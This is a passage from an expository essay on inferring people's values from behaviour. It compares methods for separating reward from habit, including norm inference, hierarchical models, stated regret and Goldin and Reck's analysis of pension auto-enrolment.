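| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first model, partly because participants said that a norm would change both what people want and what they do. The tray results do not clearly support it over the other models. The experiment tests how people infer norms, but not whether they infer them correctly.

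A later paper, *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), tested the accuracy of such inferences in a simulated world where agents collected apples and cleaned a river. Each agent had its own reward, minus a penalty for breaking any norm it believed in. A newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. When the experienced agents followed five norms, the newcomer found 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it came to believe in were real. When they followed one norm, these figures were 57% and 6%.

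Some of the false norms logically overlapped with real ones. Others were regularities with a different cause. For example, the newcomer sometimes inferred a ban on moving while the river was more than 55% dirty, when nobody did so only because the agents kept the river cleaner than that. In another experiment, three agents that started with no norms learned from each other and came to agree on several, many of which served no purpose.

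Norm inference has a clear advantage over a population-fitted default because it produces an explicit rule that a program can follow in a new environment, even if the program drops the default or lowers λ. But it does not measure how much people care about the rule. In Oldenburg and Tan's experiments, the designers set the penalty for breaking it.

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends this kind of model to relationships between people. When Alice and Bob share several dishes, a standard model would infer that each wanted to try them all. The new model also accounts for their relationship, which affects how burdensome they find an action such as sharing.

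Helping may also come from concern for the person who benefits. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model an agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level multiplied by the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group. They prove that the intrinsic rewards generally can't be recovered by observing one group, even if the analyst knows the altruism levels. Observing agents in several groups can make recovery possible if their partners behave differently enough. In the best case, this takes one extra agent and three groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on simulated games, including one about cooks who share a kitchen.

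Changing the people around someone resembles changing the stakes. A woman who cares about her neighbours will help less if a new neighbour prefers to be left alone, while someone who helps from habit may keep helping. But the model assumes that agents know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everybody. It also has a uniform default, so a habit that people bring to every group would count as part of their intrinsic reward.

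### Defaults that do not come from the population

Using a uniform default preserves the shared reward because the default isn't estimated from anyone's behaviour, but this method mistakes any non-uniform habit for reward. It recovered the concert-goer's rewards of 4, 1 and 0 only because her habit was uniform.

A uniform default also depends on how the analyst lists the options. If the analyst counts ten museums as ten separate activities, each one accounts for only 0.17% of her evenings, and the inferred reward for helping is 6.3 points higher than for any museum, instead of 4. The analyst has to decide whether a person without any reward would be as likely to choose helping as museums in general, or as likely to choose helping as each particular museum, because the record does not show which is right.

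An analyst could instead base the default on effort, giving actions that take more thought or work a lower default probability. In the earlier example, where the result of helping is worth 6 and the effort −2, a uniform default gives an inferred reward of 4. If the analyst multiplies the default odds of helping by exp(−2) to account for the effort, the inferred reward is 6. Either figure can be right, depending on whether the woman or a program does the work, so the analyst has to decide which downsides of an action matter when choosing what goes into the default.

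Thinking effort is harder to treat as neutral. In Ortega and colleagues' account of deliberation, the default represents how readily each option comes to mind. But helping may come to mind quickly because people care about it, and this default would then remove some of that value from the inferred reward.

The default could also come from another population. Suppose the residents of a second town have the same tastes in concerts and museums as the first town's residents but do not care about helping. Using their behaviour as the default gives the concert-goer a reward for helping that is 4.62 points higher than her reward for museums. This is close to the true difference of 4, and the error comes from averaging over different tastes. But the analyst has to know that the second town does not value helping. If its residents valued helping as much as the concert-goer does, that value would cancel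 out, as it does with her own town's default.

### A population mean with individual deviations

A hierarchical model estimates the shared and individual rewards together. It assumes that each person's reward is a population mean plus a personal deviation, drawn from a distribution with mean zero, such as a bell curve. In the concert and museum population, the model with a uniform default recovers the true average difference of 3.5 points between helping and museums.

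Such a model is particularly useful when a person's record is short. If the analyst has seen a woman on only three evenings, the model treats her rewards as probably near the population mean, so it estimates a high reward for helping. A method that infers rewards from departures from a population-fitted default can also treat her as probably similar to everyone else, but it then estimates a reward near zero for everything.

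Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool data in a related way to predict, for example, how commuters with different preferences would travel if a train line closed. Their method models each person's choices as a weighted combination of a few patterns that everyone shares. One person's record can therefore omit some situations, as long as other people's records cover them. The method also does the computationally intensive part of the calculation once per pattern instead of once per person. With 128 agents, this made it up to 13 times faster than a method that treats each agent separately.

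This method uses a uniform default, so the inferred rewards keep what people have in common. To fix the level of the rewards, Tran and colleagues assume that a known average of the rewards in each situation has the same known value for everyone. Like the normalisations in economics, this assumption does not remove habit from the inferred rewards. A shared habit and a shared reward would both appear as a pattern with the same weight for every person, so the data cannot distinguish them.

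A hierarchical model could include the habit as another unknown, but then the model's prior assumptions determine the answer. Suppose people choose whether to help, and a large population's behaviour fixes the sum of the mean reward for helping and the contribution of habit at 4. The contribution of habit is λ times the logarithm of the habitual odds of helping. Before seeing any data, the analyst expects both quantities to be near zero, with normally distributed uncertainty.

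| Prior standard deviation, reward | Prior standard deviation, habit | Estimated reward | Estimated habit | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.95 |

The analyst's prior determines the estimated split between value and habit, with more credit going to whichever the analyst expected to be stronger. Observing a million more people would not change any number in the table. However, if a separate experiment showed that habit contributed 1.1, the mean reward would have to be 2.9, whatever the prior.

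### Regret and stated judgements

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an analyst needs normative assumptions to separate a person's reward from their planner. Armstrong discusses possible assumptions in two posts from 2017. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he argues that observation cannot confirm such an assumption, so it is part of the definition of a person's reward rather than a way of discovering a reward that already exists.

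His main example is the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and would say they were happy to get the sword but unhappy to get the iPhone. Under the assumption, they prefer the sword, but this does not show that they are rational. They could want the sword, intend to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that they tell the truth. If they also consistently take steps to get the sword when they can, the simplest explanation is that they want it and act sensibly.

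An analyst could use regret to infer whether the concert-goer, who spends about 17 evenings a year at concerts, values helping people. If she often wishes after a concert that she had helped somebody instead, she probably does. If she regrets the evenings she spent helping, habit is a better explanation of why she helped. Her regrets would show the direction of her preference more clearly than its size, which the analyst could estimate by asking how many concerts she would give up for one evening of helping.

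People sometimes express regret they don't feel, just as they may thank a relative for an unwanted present. Armstrong notes that a detailed account of when to trust expressions of regret would make the explanation complicated again, so the analyst could no longer rely on simplicity to choose between explanations. A commenter on the post adds that some people might regret every choice they make, in which case the analyst could learn nothing about their preferences from their regret.

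The second post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, considers asking people about their values more generally. People lie and misjudge themselves. A database of statements labelled true or false would not solve this, because people would have to supply the labels. Armstrong suggests first training a system to recognise the emotions and the stories about themselves that people consider important, then using these to interpret their answers.

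Armstrong illustrates the role of such stories with three versions of an experiment on what people will pay for a product. In the first, they hear a random number beforehand, and a higher number makes them offer more. Almost everyone calls this a bias. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them in private, and in the third, the seller does so in public. Armstrong considers it perfectly rational to let a public insult affect the price, and places the private insult somewhere between that and a bias. The behaviour changes in all three versions, but people differ in how relevant they think the cause is.

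An analyst has to make a similar judgement when people help because their parents took them along as children. Some would call this an accident of upbringing, like the random number, while others would say this is how people come to care about their neighbours. An analyst who asks people about their values will have to decide what to do when they disagree.

### People who ignore the default option

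Behaviour provides some evidence about habit when something changes the habit but not the value, as automatic enrolment in a pension plan does. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) uses automatic enrolment to estimate how many employees actually want to enrol.

Let p₀ be the share of employees who enrol when they have to opt in, and p₁ the share who stay enrolled when they have to opt out. Anyone who opts in has acted against the default option, so Goldin and Reck infer that they want to enrol. Similarly, anyone who opts out does not want to. Among the employees who would make the same choice under both systems, the share who prefer enrolment is

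p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁).

The formula assumes that the default option does not change what employees want, that the employees under the two systems are otherwise similar, and that nobody enrols only when enrolment is not the default. It also assumes that people who would choose the same thing under both systems choose what they prefer. The analyst does not need to observe the same employee under both systems.

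Goldin and Reck applied the formula to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. There, 49.1% of employees enrolled when they had to opt in, and 85.9% stayed enrolled when enrolment was automatic. So 63.2% would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

The preferences of the other 36.8% are harder to estimate. If none of them wanted to enrol, 49.1% of the whole workforce would want to, and if all of them did, 85.9% would. Goldin and Reck found that demographic groups with more consistent choices contained more people who preferred enrolment, so 77.7% is probably too high for the employees whose choices were inconsistent. When they assumed that employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have similar preferences, they estimated that 75% of the workforce wanted to enrol. A model in which employees follow the default option when little is at stake gave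 an estimate of 69%.

The choice formula gives a similar answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that all employees have the same reward for enrolling and that the default changes only their habit. The log-odds of enrolling are −0.04 under opt-in and 1.81 under opt-out. If the two defaults shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the reward accounts for the average, 0.89, and 71% would enrol if habit favoured neither option. An analyst who assumed that opt-in is neutral would infer almost no preference for enrolment. Changing the habit therefore narrows the range of possible rewards, but recovering a single value still requires an assumption about what a neutral habit is.

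Goldin and Reck also suggest varying how strongly the default influences people, for example by simplifying a form. In their invented example, customers decide whether a company may use their data. With the original form, 40% agree under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, so 75% make the same choice under both. A clearer form raises this consistent share to 95%, but raises agreement under opt-in only to 45%. Therefore only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were already consistent. This inference assumes that the clearer form changes nobody's preferences.

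A town could run a similar test by registering some residents as volunteers unless they opt out, and asking others to opt in. This would show how many people want to volunteer, but it would not show how strongly they want to or detect a habit that is equally strong under both systems. People who volunteer because they grew up doing it may register either way, and the method would count them as wanting to. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the same problem for savings. Someone who cares too much about the present may refuse to enrol under both systems, although saving would be better for them.

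### Comparing the methods

A useful test is the earlier explanation of the concert-goer's behaviour in which she and everyone else are indifferent to helping but help on 93.6% of evenings out of habit. The correct reward for helping is then 0, the same as for a museum visit.

| Method | What separates value from habit | Result for helping, relative to a museum visit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared term with known individual rewards | Nothing | 4 |
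| Norms as shared constraints | How people react to violations | Probably a norm, unless the lack of complaints counts against it |
| Uniform default | The assumption that habit favours no option | 4 |
| Hierarchical model | A separate measurement of habit, or a prior | 4 with a uniform default, otherwise depends on the prior |
| Regret and stated judgements | The assumption that people's accounts are accurate | About 0, if they are |
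| Changing the default option | A change that affects habit but not value | About 0, if the change removes the habit |

The population-fitted default puts helping 0.62 points above a museum visit in this case. That is closer to the truth than 4, but only by luck, because the default also gives 0.62 when everyone values helping at 4.

The methods can also be combined. In the hierarchical model with equal prior uncertainty about reward and habit, behaviour alone gave an estimate of 2.0 for the reward, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Suppose the analyst also asks people how many concerts they would give up to help a neighbour, and their answers suggest a reward of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a reward of 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.47, and leaves 0.7 as the contribution of habit. This result depends on the assumption that people's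 answers reflect what they value. If the survey merely recorded their habits, the combined estimate would be misleading, but its standard deviation would be just as small.
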